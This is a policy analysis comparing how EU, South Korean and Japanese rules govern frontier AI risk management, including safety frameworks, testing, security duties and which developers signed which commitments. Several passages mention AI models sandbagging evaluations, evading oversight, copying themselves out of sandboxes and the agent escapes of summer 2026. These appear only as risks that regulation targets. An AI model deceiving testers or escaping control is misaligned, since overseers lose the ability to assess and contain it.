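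### The safety framework

A signatory begins by writing a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will manage the systemic risks of its models. The framework must cover when the company will test a model during training, how much risk it will accept, and what safeguards it will add as models become more dangerous. It must also explain whether governments or other outsiders influence decisions to proceed, and estimate when the company expects to build a model more dangerous than any it has. That estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and could give the AI Office some warning before a dangerous model exists.

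The company must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days. The company then reviews the framework every 12 months, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests the risks of one of its models are no longer acceptable.

During training, signatories run quick, often automated tests at points they choose. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written for a hypothetical developer, proposes testing at every doubling of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. A run that grew from 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP would include at least five such tests. The template also proposes tests after each later stage of training, and before the developer gives the model new tools or lets new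 teams use it.

Before release, the company must identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the whole procedure.

### Testing what the model can do

For this analysis, the company gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as past incidents and interviews with experts. It also tests the model, works out step by step how the harm might happen, and estimates the probability and severity. Under the Code, the estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate".

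The tests depend on the danger. For biological weapons, a company might start with a set of technical questions and then run an uplift study, in which some novices attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. The difference between the groups shows how much the model helps, which a question set cannot show. For loss of control, a company might simulate a situation in which the model could evade oversight, or study "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately trained to have a dangerous trait.

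A test result is only a lower limit on what a model can do, because someone else may get it to do more. Signatories must therefore match the skill of the attackers they are worried about by improving prompts, adding tools, allowing more computation for each answer or fine-tuning the model. They must also reduce the chance that the model deceives testers, for instance by deliberately performing badly. Where appropriate, testers get a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, because a low score might otherwise mean only that the model refused to answer.

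Rare behaviour is especially hard to test for. If a model tries to escape its environment once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of missing it. Users might then run the model millions of times. The Code's standards for good evaluations call for large enough samples but set no fixed number. For time, they treat at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

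Signatories must also have qualified outsiders evaluate the model, with two exceptions. The first applies if a company started looking early but could not find anyone suitable. It must then treat the missing evaluation as a further source of uncertainty. The second applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and the company must know of nothing else that makes the new model materially more dangerous.

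The reference model can be one that was on the market before the Code appeared and so never went through the procedure. This matters little for a new frontier model, which would normally score higher than the older model, but it could matter more for a smaller model whose dangers the benchmarks miss.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The provider decides how much risk is acceptable. For each of the four risks that the Code specifies, it must define measurable tiers of increasing danger based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. It must then justify why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable.

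METR points out that the Code does not prescribe particular tiers, and gives its own examples. A model reaches METR's cyber tier when it can succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company would need security strong enough to stop most malicious attackers from stealing its weights. Before offering it to outsiders, the company would have to verify the identity of customers who wanted its advanced hacking abilities. METR warns that the template's safeguards may not be sufficient for the tiers they are assigned to.

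The Code also requires a company to leave a safety margin for errors in its test results, but does not fix the margin's size. For example, a company that adopts METR's cyber tier might find that its model solves five-hour challenges half the time. If outsiders have previously got its models to complete tasks twice as long as its own testers could, it would be sensible to treat the true figure as ten hours, which puts the model in the tier.

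There is a good argument for leaving these choices to developers. Nobody yet knows exactly at what test score a biological attack becomes likely, and a threshold set by law in 2025 might have been useless by 2026. Developers also know the most about their own models and safeguards.

The company making the judgement has a conflict of interest, because it profits from the release. Two companies could set very different limits for the same danger, and a company could loosen a limit that its model is about to cross. The Code makes it harder to loosen a limit quietly, because the company must record and explain each change to its framework and give the AI Office the new version.

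The framework must also be "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond the best practice providers accept among themselves, so companies cannot lower the standard by all relaxing their limits together. But the AI Office would have to show what the state of the art was, which is difficult in such a young field.

### When the risk is too high

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory can proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or soon will be, it must first bring them down. The measure lists three things to do:

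- keep the model off the market, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary"
- add safety or security measures
- identify, analyse and judge the risks again

The words "as necessary" leave the company some choice. It does not have to abandon a model it can make safe enough, and it might offer a risky model only to vetted biologists. But it has committed not to go ahead while it judges the risk unacceptable.

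The commitment covers continued development and the company's own use as well as sales, so a signatory that found a model too dangerous to sell could not simply give it to its engineers. This partly closes the gap for internal deployment, although how far the Act itself applies before a release is still disputed.

Possible safety measures include removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and giving access to a few users first. The measures must be robust enough for the way the company plans to distribute the model. Training a model to refuse may work reasonably well if customers can reach it only through the company's own interface, but it would probably not be enough if the weights are published, since anyone could fine-tune the refusals away.

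Security measures are meant to stop people from stealing the model and to stop the model from copying itself to outside systems. They must at least protect against insiders and against a private group roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. The Code does not expressly include foreign intelligence services in this minimum. But companies must also consider other attackers they expect, and they would find it hard to argue that no government wants to steal a frontier model.

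The Code includes AI models among possible insider threats and lists sandboxes (isolated environments for running code) as a protection against them. After the agent escapes of summer 2026, a company has little reason to assume that a sandbox is enough.

These security commitments no longer apply to a model once the weights of a more capable one are available for download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. Article 55 contains no such exception, so a provider that relied on this one would still have to show that it protected its model adequately under the Act.

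### The model report

A signatory must explain its decision to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report. The report explains in detail why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. It also includes the test results, any available reports from outside evaluators, the safeguards and their limitations, and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

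The company must attach at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If a model scored badly on a biology test, the samples might show whether it lacked the knowledge or declined to answer. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it, but this exception could apply to an American developer's results on nuclear weapons.

The Office normally receives the report by the day of release. If the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. A developer that notified the Commission on 1 June 2027 and released its model on 1 October would have to finish its framework by 29 June, but might not deliver the full report until 22 October. The shorter version must give the reasons for proceeding but need not include the full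 test results, so the model could be on sale for three weeks before the Office saw them.

The report is a notification, and the Code does not require the company to wait for the Office's approval or reply. The company must update the report if something undermines the justification, and at least every six months for its most capable models, unless they have not changed or a better one is about to replace them. Signatories publish only summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

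### Responsibility inside the company

So that someone in the company has to act on the assessment, Commitment 8 requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate.

Companies can divide responsibility for managing risk in different ways, but the Code describes one arrangement that is presumed to be sufficient. A board committee oversees the process, and the executives in charge of research and products manage the risks that their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how they do this and must not also run research or product development. This separation is valuable because a head of product whose launch is late has a reason to accept a weak safety case. An internal auditor or similar person checks whether the whole process works.

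The company must also provide enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". Examples include staff reporting in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and the company not retaliating against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study from October, examines how to interpret the Code's commitment on risk responsibility and what companies should do first. It considers the commitment's wording, context and purpose, and compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries. It focuses on how to allocate responsibilities, which it finds needs the most clarification, and provides a detailed checklist.

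One of the principles it applies is *effet utile*, under which lawyers prefer a reading that gives a rule practical effect. This could matter a good deal if a company appoints a chief risk officer who learns about a launch only after the date is fixed. The appointment would match the Code's description but hardly achieve its purpose. Even so, the Code does not give the risk officer a veto over a release.

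### South Korea's duties under Article 32

South Korea's Article 32 is much shorter. According to a summary by NYCU, a Taiwanese university, the operator of a covered system must identify, assess and mitigate risks over the system's life, run a risk management system for safety accidents, and submit the results to MSIT. MSIT can investigate if the minister suspects a breach of any of these duties, according to Shin & Kim.

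This resembles the EU procedure in outline. The main difference is that Article 32 gives operators no rule for deciding when the remaining risk is too high. An operator does not have to define risk tiers, leave a safety margin or justify going ahead. It must reduce risks, but a company could argue that it had done so by making a very dangerous model slightly less dangerous.

The safety notice could add a limit on acceptable risk, but the draft of August 2026 does not seem to. BSA, a trade association, objects in detail to the draft's definitions, allocation of duties and deadlines. It would surely have commented on such a limit, but it never mentions one. NYCU hoped that the ministry would take account of two international standards, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, which help a company organise its risk management but do not limit how dangerous a model may be.

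It is also unclear when the ministry would see the results. According to Baker Botts, the first draft of the notice, from September 2025, required operators to submit them within three months of "confirmation", presumably that the system was covered, then every year, and within a month of a material change or a new risk. An operator could therefore confirm in June that its system was covered, start selling it in July and submit its first results in September. BSA did not mention these deadlines in its objections to the 2026 draft, so the ministry may have changed them.

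The guidelines that accompanied the first draft included good practice for monitoring and adversarial testing (red-teaming). An operator that followed them might do much of what the EU's Code requires. But an operator could say it had assessed the risk whether it asked its model a hundred questions about pathogens or ran a months-long uplift study.

### Industry's objections to the draft notice

In December 2025, BSA urged the government to suspend all the act's regulatory provisions for companies, Articles 31 to 36, before they took effect, but the government went ahead. By August 2026, BSA was asking only for a delay to the safety notice, arguing that companies would prepare documents and assessment procedures for rules that might soon change, and then have to redo the work.

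That is a real drawback, but delay also prolongs the period in which operators have a binding duty and only non-binding advice. Much of the work would also be useful under almost any later version of the rules. For example, a company that had tested whether its model helps with biological weapons could still use the results if the ministry changed a form.

BSA also wants the notice to apply Article 32 to models instead of systems, much as CCIA did when it objected to the draft decree. This makes sense for catastrophic risks, because the dangerous knowledge is mostly in the model. But some risks depend on the product. For example, a model with access to a company's servers can do damage that it couldn't do in a translation app.

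BSA also asks that developers not be automatically responsible for risks that arise when someone else modifies their model. It argues that the developer cannot know or control what data and techniques the other company will use. This argument is fair for modifications that nobody could have predicted, but less convincing for removing safeguards from an open-weight model, which a developer can easily foresee.

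One of the amendment bills that 안 describes, introduced by Kim Hyun and other lawmakers in June 2026, would add duties for operators to set limits on an AI agent's permissions in advance and to manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. These duties would be more concrete than anything in Article 32. An operator that set no limits would clearly be in breach, though the bill would not by itself stop an agent from exceeding its permissions.

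### What Japan asks of advanced developers

Japan has two main sets of guidance, both voluntary. The guidelines issued under the AI Promotion Act in December 2025 apply to everyone who develops or uses AI, including foreign companies that offer services in Japan. According to Clifford Chance, they encourage companies to set up and keep improving a system for governing AI that follows standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. Companies should also explain where training data and outputs come from, give users the information they need, plan how to keep operating if an AI system causes trouble, and take account of copyright holders.

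The guidelines give general safety advice on unlawful misuse and malfunctions. They do not define "appropriate" development, and each company chooses measures that suit its circumstances. They offer little detail on how thoroughly a developer should test a frontier model.

The AI Guidelines for Business, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, are more useful on this point, because they refer developers of the most advanced systems to the Hiroshima code of conduct. The code contains eleven actions, several of which resemble the EU's duties:

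- test the system before and during deployment, using both internal and independent external testers
- look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after deployment, and deal with them
- publish the system's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses
- adopt and disclose a risk management policy
- protect the model's weights with physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders

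The remaining actions cover areas such as sharing information, labelling AI-generated content, safety research, technical standards and personal data. A developer that took all this seriously would do much of what the EU requires. But the Hiroshima code has no tiers or safety margins, and it does not require developers to send the Japanese government a report before releasing a model.

### Whether any text can oblige a developer not to release a model

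None of the three laws requires a developer to get a licence or official approval before releasing a frontier model. Only the rules on managing risk, or an order from an authority, could therefore prohibit a release.

The EU's Code comes closest, because a signatory commits not to proceed with a model unless it has found the model's systemic risks acceptable. This condition is definite, and an outsider can partly check it. If a company's framework treated a certain level of hacking ability as unacceptable, and its own tests showed that the model had reached that level, releasing the model would clearly breach the commitment. But the company writes the framework, runs most of the tests and judges the results, so a developer that mistakenly believed its model was safe could still release it.

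A provider that has not signed the Code has only Article 55 to follow. The article does not mention withholding a model, but it requires providers to mitigate systemic risks. If no safeguard would reduce a risk enough, keeping the model off the market might be the only mitigation left, and releasing it would then be a breach. This is a reasonable reading, though a provider could reply that mitigating a risk does not require eliminating it. It could add that the Act separately empowers the Commission to restrict, withdraw or recall models, which suggests that the legislature wanted an authority to decide whether to keep a model off the market.

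The same argument can be made in South Korea, but it is weaker because neither Article 32 nor, apparently, the draft notice indicates how far an operator must reduce a risk. An operator could assess its system, add some safeguards, submit results that show a serious remaining danger and still claim to have done everything Article 32 requires. The ministry could respond with a suspension or corrective order under Article 40. Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act* puts the maximum fine for disobeying such an order at 30 million won, which is negligible for a frontier developer.

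Under the Hiroshima code in Japan's guidance, organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI systems in ways that facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. Unlike the EU's Code, this standard does not depend on limits the developer sets for itself. But it is a recommendation, so a developer could ignore it without breaking Japanese law.

The AI Promotion Act lets the government take "other necessary measures" when someone uses AI for improper purposes or in inappropriate ways. Clifford Chance notes that the act does not clearly define the scope of these measures. The phrase follows guidance, advice and information, so it more naturally covers similar steps than a ban on releasing a model.

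## Whether the code and the guidelines bind anyone

The EU's Code of Practice and Japan's guidelines are both voluntary. But a provider that rejects the Code must still meet its duties under Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, and must show the Commission that it does so in some other way. By contrast, a developer that rejects Japan's guidelines has little more than a general duty to cooperate with the government.

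### How the Code gets its legal effect

Under Article 55(2), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers of systemic-risk models can show that they meet their duties by relying on a code of practice, complying with a harmonised standard (a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request), or demonstrating "alternative adequate means of compliance". Article 53(4) sets out much the same options for the basic duties of all general-purpose model providers.

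A standard offers more protection than a code. A provider that complies with a standard gets a presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covers, so the Commission must treat the provider as compliant with them unless it can show otherwise. A signatory of the Code gets no such presumption. If the AI Office doubts a signatory's tests for cyberattack risks, the company can answer that it did what the Code recommends, but the Office may still find the tests inadequate. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) describes a code as a temporary tool until standards are ready.

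Signing the Code mainly simplifies a provider's dealings with the regulator. The Commission says it will focus on checking whether signatories keep to the Code. Other providers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. A provider can sign only some of the Code's three chapters, but it then loses the benefit for the duties that the other chapters cover.

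### What the adequacy assessment did

On 1 August 2025, the day before Chapter V began to apply, the Commission published its opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the Code remained non-binding. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission also left open the possibility of adapting the Code after further monitoring, and the European AI Board, which represents the member states, was to assess it separately.

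These assessments concerned the text of the Code, not whether any company's practices were adequate. They allowed signatories to rely on the Code but put no new duty on companies that had not signed.

Until July 2026, Article 56(6) let the Commission approve a code through an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation, and give it "general validity within the Union". The Act did not explain what that meant. On one reading, approval would have made the Code the only accepted way to show compliance, even for companies that had refused to sign it. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* removed this power. The reason given in Recital 41 is that codes have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity, so formal approval is not strictly necessary.

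The amendment left a loose end. Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code, although the procedure for approving one has gone. Read literally, it could require even signatories to demonstrate other means of compliance. Recital 41 points the other way, since it says that providers should be able to rely on codes assessed as adequate. (It cites Article 54(2), on authorised representatives, where it must mean Article 55(2).)

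The Commission may still be able to make detailed rules binding. Under paragraph 9 of *Article 56* (Future of Life Institute), it can adopt common rules for all providers if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. The Commission must keep evaluating the Code, so a future negative finding might allow it to adopt such rules. A provider could object that the paragraph covers only the first assessment, in 2025.

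### Whether a breach of the Code is punishable

The Commission cannot fine a company simply for breaking the Code. The European Commission's *Article 101* gives four grounds for a fine, all of which require intent or negligence:

- infringing the relevant provisions of the Act
- failing to answer a request for information, or answering it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly
- failing to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested
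- failing to give the Commission access to a model for evaluation

A breach of the Code can therefore lead to a fine only if it also falls under one of these grounds. If a signatory sends its full model report a month late, the delay alone would probably not justify a fine, because Article 55 does not mention such a report. But the AI Office could formally request the report, and the company could then be fined for withholding it. If the signatory instead skipped all testing for biological weapons risks, it would breach both the Code and, almost certainly, the duty in Article 55 to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods.

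The Code can also affect the size of a fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to take account of commitments made in codes of practice, and under the guidelines, fulfilling those commitments may count as a mitigating factor. But the article does not say that commitments can only reduce a fine. If a company promised a safeguard and knowingly left it out, the promise might help show that the infringement was intentional.

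The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that for the first year the AI Office would presume that signatories were acting in good faith even if they had not yet implemented every commitment.

### Japan's guidelines and the duty to cooperate

Article 13 of Japan's AI Promotion Act requires the government to issue guidelines but does not require companies to follow them. Any duty to do so would have to come from Article 7, on cooperation with government measures, and law firms describe that article differently. White & Case writes that businesses must "comply with any policies" that national or local government creates under the act. Oh-Ebashi (2025), a Japanese law firm, describes only obligations to make an effort and cooperate within a non-binding framework.

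The official translation's "must cooperate" fits Oh-Ebashi's reading better. The difference between the readings has limited practical effect, because the guidelines let each company choose its own measures. Even a strict duty to comply with them would require very little.

Under Article 16, the government collects information about AI in Japan and abroad, analyses cases in which improper use has infringed people's rights, and gives companies guidance and advice based on what it learns. The article provides for no inspections, and companies face no penalty for withholding documents. An investigation of a frontier model would therefore depend on public information and whatever the developer chose to share.

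Oh-Ebashi says that a company that fails to cooperate may receive guidance, recommendations or other measures. Under Article 32 of Japan's Administrative Procedure Act, guidance depends on voluntary cooperation, and officials must not disadvantage anyone for declining to follow it. This makes it difficult to read the undefined "other necessary measures" in the AI Promotion Act as allowing an unstated sanction.

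### Indirect pressure to follow voluntary texts

Governments can make a voluntary text binding by writing it into a contract. White & Case reports that the study group whose findings shaped the Japanese act recommended guidelines for government procurement. Japan's Digital Agency issued guidelines for generative AI in May 2025, with purchasing checklists for ministries. A supplier that broke a contract term based on them could lose the contract. But this only affects companies that want to sell to the Japanese state, and there is little sign so far that a frontier developer has changed its safety testing to win such business.

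Voluntary texts can also matter in court. According to Clifford Chance, following Japan's guidelines would count in directors' favour if someone accused them of neglecting their duties after an AI incident. This gives directors a reason to follow the guidelines, but ignoring them would not necessarily be a breach of duty.

The guidelines would help people harmed by AI if a court treated a departure from them as negligence. The best evidence on whether one would comes from medicine. In 1996 Japan's Supreme Court considered a doctor who had a patient's blood pressure checked every five minutes after an anaesthetic, as was then common, although the drug's package insert specified every two. The court held that a doctor who departs from such instructions without good reason is presumed negligent if an accident results. However, the AI guidelines are much less precise than the insert, so a court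 would struggle to say exactly when a developer had failed to assess risks "appropriately".

In the EU, the binding duties are likely to matter more than the Code in such cases. A new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and requires courts to presume that a product is defective if it did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the damage suffered. Article 55 might count as such a requirement. The Code could not, because it is voluntary, but it could still help a court decide what Article 55 requires.

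The Code could gain some legal force through consumer law. Under the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, a company may be misleading consumers if it advertises that it is bound by a code of conduct and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in it. This might apply to a signatory that mentioned the Code in its advertising, if the claim was likely to affect what consumers bought.

Other laws apply whether or not a company has accepted any guidance. Oh-Ebashi lists Japan's rules on personal information, copyright and consumer protection. A company could be liable under them if, for instance, its AI used customers' data for an undisclosed purpose, or if the company published a misleading AI-generated product description without checking it. But these laws would not require a developer to test whether its model can help with a pathogen or evade a shutdown.

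The Japanese government's remaining way to influence developers is publicity. In October 2025 it publicly asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright with Sora 2, its video generator, which was producing clips of well-known anime characters. The digital minister at the time, Masaaki Taira, suggested that the government might use the AI Promotion Act if the company did not act voluntarily. OpenAI had promised copyright holders more control about a week before the request, so complaints from the public and the industry may have influenced the company more than the government did. The case shows that the government is willing to criticise a frontier developer by name. It had plenty of evidence because anyone could watch the videos, but it would know much less about a dangerous capability that only the developer had tested for.

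Japan has considered using publicity more systematically. Oh-Ebashi notes that policy discussions included naming companies that refuse to cooperate, but that no formal mechanism exists. Clifford Chance confirms that the December 2025 guidelines do not mention one. Under a separate draft code on intellectual property from the same month, generative AI companies would be expected to publish how they apply its principles or explain why they do not. A similar rule for dangerous capabilities would at least show which companies had disclosed nothing.

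### South Korea's binding act and non-binding guidelines

South Korea falls between the EU and Japan. Article 32 of its AI Basic Act binds operators of covered systems, as Article 55 binds providers in the EU, but the ministry's guidelines have less legal effect than the Code because the South Korean act has no equivalent of Article 55(2). An operator can offer its adherence to the guidelines as evidence that it managed its risks, but the act does not specify how much weight the ministry should give that evidence. An operator that ignores the guidelines does not have to demonstrate an adequate alternative.

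The safety notice could change this. Article 32 directs the minister to set out by notice how operators should carry out their duties, and Korean courts generally treat a notice that fills in a statute this way as binding together with it. If the ministry adopts the notice, it could point to a specific rule that an operator had broken, instead of arguing about what it means to "reduce" a risk. The ministry could thus give its detailed rules legal force, which the Commission can no longer give the Code by approving it.

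### One developer that refuses both texts

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and sells it in the EU and Japan. The developer considers the Code excessive and refuses to sign it, as Meta did in July 2025, according to PPC Land. The developer also ignores Japan's guidelines.

In the EU, the refusal is lawful, but the European Commission expects the developer to report how it intends to comply. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* include these reports among the documents to submit through its secure platform. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the developer's measures with those in the Code. For example, the developer might have no capability tiers but let an independent laboratory decide whether each model is safe enough to release. The AI Office could accept this as an adequate alternative.

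The developer could decline to do the gap analysis, because the guidelines that suggest it are not binding. But Article 55(2) still requires it to demonstrate adequate means of compliance, and failing to do so would probably infringe the Act. It could also be fined for ignoring a formal request for information. If it disagreed with the Commission about what Article 55 requires, the Court of Justice would make the final decision, and might find that the article requires less than the Code does. A developer confident of that outcome has a reason not to sign the Code.

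Suppose Japanese officials read in a newspaper that the model has given users accurate instructions for making a nerve agent. They can study the case, ask the developer for its test results and recommend better safeguards, but the AI Promotion Act does not let them make the developer explain how it tested the model. If the developer doesn't reply, the government could criticise it publicly or ask parliament for a stronger law.

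### The case for and against soft law

Speed is the best-supported argument for soft law. Japan issued its guidelines less than four months after the AI Promotion Act took full effect, and updated its older guidelines for businesses within a year of publishing them. The EU's Code took about ten months to draft and missed its legal deadline of 2 May 2025 by over two months. But the EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption. South Korea's safety notice was still a draft eleven months after its first version.

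Soft law may also encourage companies to talk to regulators. If anything a developer admits can lead to a fine, its lawyers will want to control what its engineers say. The AI Office encourages informal cooperation while a model is still in training, when it is disputed whether the Act applies. A developer might then mention a worrying test result months before it has to submit a report.

There is some evidence that voluntary cooperation works. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that the AI Office received information from providers and held technical discussions with them during the year before it could impose fines. The office still prefers such discussions, and may use its formal powers when they are not enough. But the providers already had binding duties and knew when enforcement would start, so their cooperation is better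 evidence for voluntary methods backed by law than for Japan's approach.

The main objection to soft law is that it works least well on the developers that most need it. If a careful company spends months testing for weapons risks and delays a profitable release, a careless competitor might skip the tests and take its customers. The careful company then has a reason to test less next time. A binding minimum, if enforced, protects careful companies from this pressure.

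The EU's Code also has an accountability problem. Independent experts drafted it, and developers attended special workshops with them. The European Parliament could comment on the drafts, but no parliament voted on the result. Yet the Commission suggests that even companies that refused to sign should compare themselves with it. The problem is much smaller for Japan's guidelines because little depends on them.

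Defenders of Japan's approach can reply that the government can legislate if voluntary measures fail, and that parliament can act quickly, since it passed the AI Promotion Act only three months after the cabinet submitted it. A few months' delay may be acceptable for harms that build up gradually, such as misleading advertising, but if the first clear failure is an epidemic, a new law would come too late for its victims.

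## Which developers accepted which commitments

Most leading American developers and France's Mistral have signed the EU's Code of Practice. Meta refused to sign, and xAI (now SpaceXAI) signed only the Safety and Security chapter. In September 2026 the European Commission's list of signatories included no major Chinese, Korean or Japanese developer. Several large Japanese companies have instead published reports under the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary scheme in which organisations describe how they apply the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. The OECD runs the scheme and keeps a table of the reports.

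For South Korea it is unclear which foreign developers have appointed a local representative or sent safety results to the science ministry, MSIT.

| Developer | EU Code of Practice | Hiroshima reports | Representative in South Korea | Safety results sent to MSIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft | Signed | 2025 and 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google | Signed | 2025, probably 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
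| Amazon | Signed | 2025 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Mistral | Signed | None | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | None | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta | Refused | None | Unclear | Unclear |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu | Not listed | None | Unclear | Unclear |
| LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver | Not listed | None | Not needed | Probably not due |
| NTT, NEC, Fujitsu, Rakuten, KDDI, Hitachi | Not listed | 2025 and 2026 | Unclear | Probably not due |
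| SoftBank, Preferred Networks | Not listed | 2025 | Unclear | Probably not due |

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Some of the companies that did not sign the Code had earlier made similar commitments. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included all eight American and European developers in the table, China's Zhipu, and South Korea's Naver and Samsung Electronics, but no Japanese company. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025 and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

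The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments were stricter on paper than Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, but each company chose its own thresholds and no authority could enforce the commitments. Naver published its framework within weeks, and Meta published one shortly before the deadline, the Paris summit. Mistral and Zhipu apparently missed the deadline.

Signatories to the EU's Code must write a similar framework, but they must also send it to a regulator. Meta accepted the first arrangement and refused the Code, so it presumably does not object to safety frameworks as such.

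### Changes to the list of signatories

Kroet (2025) reports that the Commission's first list, published on 1 August 2025, had about 26 companies. A later version of the Commission's page had 28, not counting xAI. By September 2026 the number had fallen to 21, because eight small firms, such as Lawise and Humane Technology, had left and one, AI Studio Delta, had joined. No large developer had left or joined.

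The Commission does not explain the departures. A signatory can withdraw at any time, but the Commission also says in its answers about the Code that it lists only companies that agree to be listed. A missing name therefore does not prove that a company withdrew or never signed. This uncertainty is small for the largest developers, which would have little reason to hide that they had signed.

xAI is the only company listed as having signed a single chapter, so the others appear to have accepted all three. The safety chapter has little effect on many of them because it is meant for providers of systemic-risk models. The Commission says most providers to which the systemic-risk duties are relevant have signed the Code and are implementing it.

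Google signed the Code with reservations. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it acknowledges that the final text was better than earlier drafts but warns that the Act and the Code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that OpenAI explained in July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code.

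Signing also gives a company a chance to influence how the AI Office applies the Code. The Office chairs a taskforce of signatories, which first met on 30 January 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*, reports that its members include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft and that the taskforce will coordinate on guidance, technical developments and research.

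Signatures to the Code do not automatically carry over to later versions. The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by summer 2027. If the text changes, the Office will invite signatories to sign again. A developer that found the new version too strict could then decline it without having to announce a withdrawal.

### Why Meta refused and xAI signed one chapter

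Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the EU AI Code of Practice, saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". He gave as reasons that the Code creates legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures go far beyond the AI Act (Hello Partner, *Meta Refuses to Sign EU AI Code of Practice in Shocking Statement*).

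The second reason has some support in the text of the Act. Article 55 does not mention risk tiers, outside evaluators or a report to the AI Office around the day of release, all of which the Code requires. The Commission would reply that these are ways of carrying out the Act's broader duties. The complaint about uncertainty is harder to understand, because a company that doesn't sign has to work out for itself what the AI Office will accept instead.

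Meta has since signed a different EU code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which covers watermarks and labels and has no rules on weapons or loss of control. It announced the decision on 28 July 2026 but warned that too many labels could overwhelm people. PPC Land (2026) points out that a company can reject one code and accept the other without contradicting itself. Meta's decision suggests that it objects to the contents of the general-purpose code rather than to signing any EU code.

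xAI announced its choice on 31 July 2025, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The company said that it supports AI safety and would sign that chapter, but it considered the requirements on transparency and copyright harmful, as Outlook Business (2025) reports. It must now show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on those two subjects.

xAI signed only the safety chapter. For managing the risks of a dangerous model, this is almost as useful as signing all three chapters, because the other two mostly concern documentation and copyright. Meta has accepted none of the safety chapter's commitments.

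### What the Hiroshima reports contain

The G7 began the Hiroshima process in May 2023 and finalised the questionnaire for the reports in December 2024. By March 2026, 25 organisations had reported, nine of them Japanese companies, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute. Another 31 reports followed between June and September 2026, after the OECD introduced a simpler version of the questionnaire.

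OECD's *Inside AI risk management* lists the seven themes that the questions cover, including how an organisation identifies and evaluates risks, secures its information, handles incidents and labels AI-generated content. The new version combines tick-boxes with written answers, so readers can count how many organisations follow a practice and see how they do it.

The reports are fairly short. In 2025 the Japanese company ABEJA submitted 10 pages and Amazon submitted 23, according to an appendix in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). A report describes an organisation's practices in general. Unlike the model report under the EU's Code, it does not have to include test results for a particular model.

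Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or use AI agents, and 20 of those reported specific practices for identifying the risks. But according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, only eight described assessments that cover the agent's surroundings as well as its model, such as its tools, the data it can reach and the systems it connects to. This matters after the escapes of summer 2026, because an agent's access to other systems largely determines how much damage it can do. However, an organisation might make such assessments without describing them, and many of the 31 are not frontier developers.

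The scheme now attracts many organisations that only use AI. Organisations that reported in 2026 include the Paris transport operator RATP and South Korea's Fayston Preparatory School. The only other South Korean report that year came from the company By My Side Labs. Ten French organisations had reported by mid-November, but Mistral was not one of them.

No Chinese developer has reported either. They may not be allowed to, since the OECD accepts reports only from organisations based in eligible jurisdictions.

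### Who reads and checks the reports

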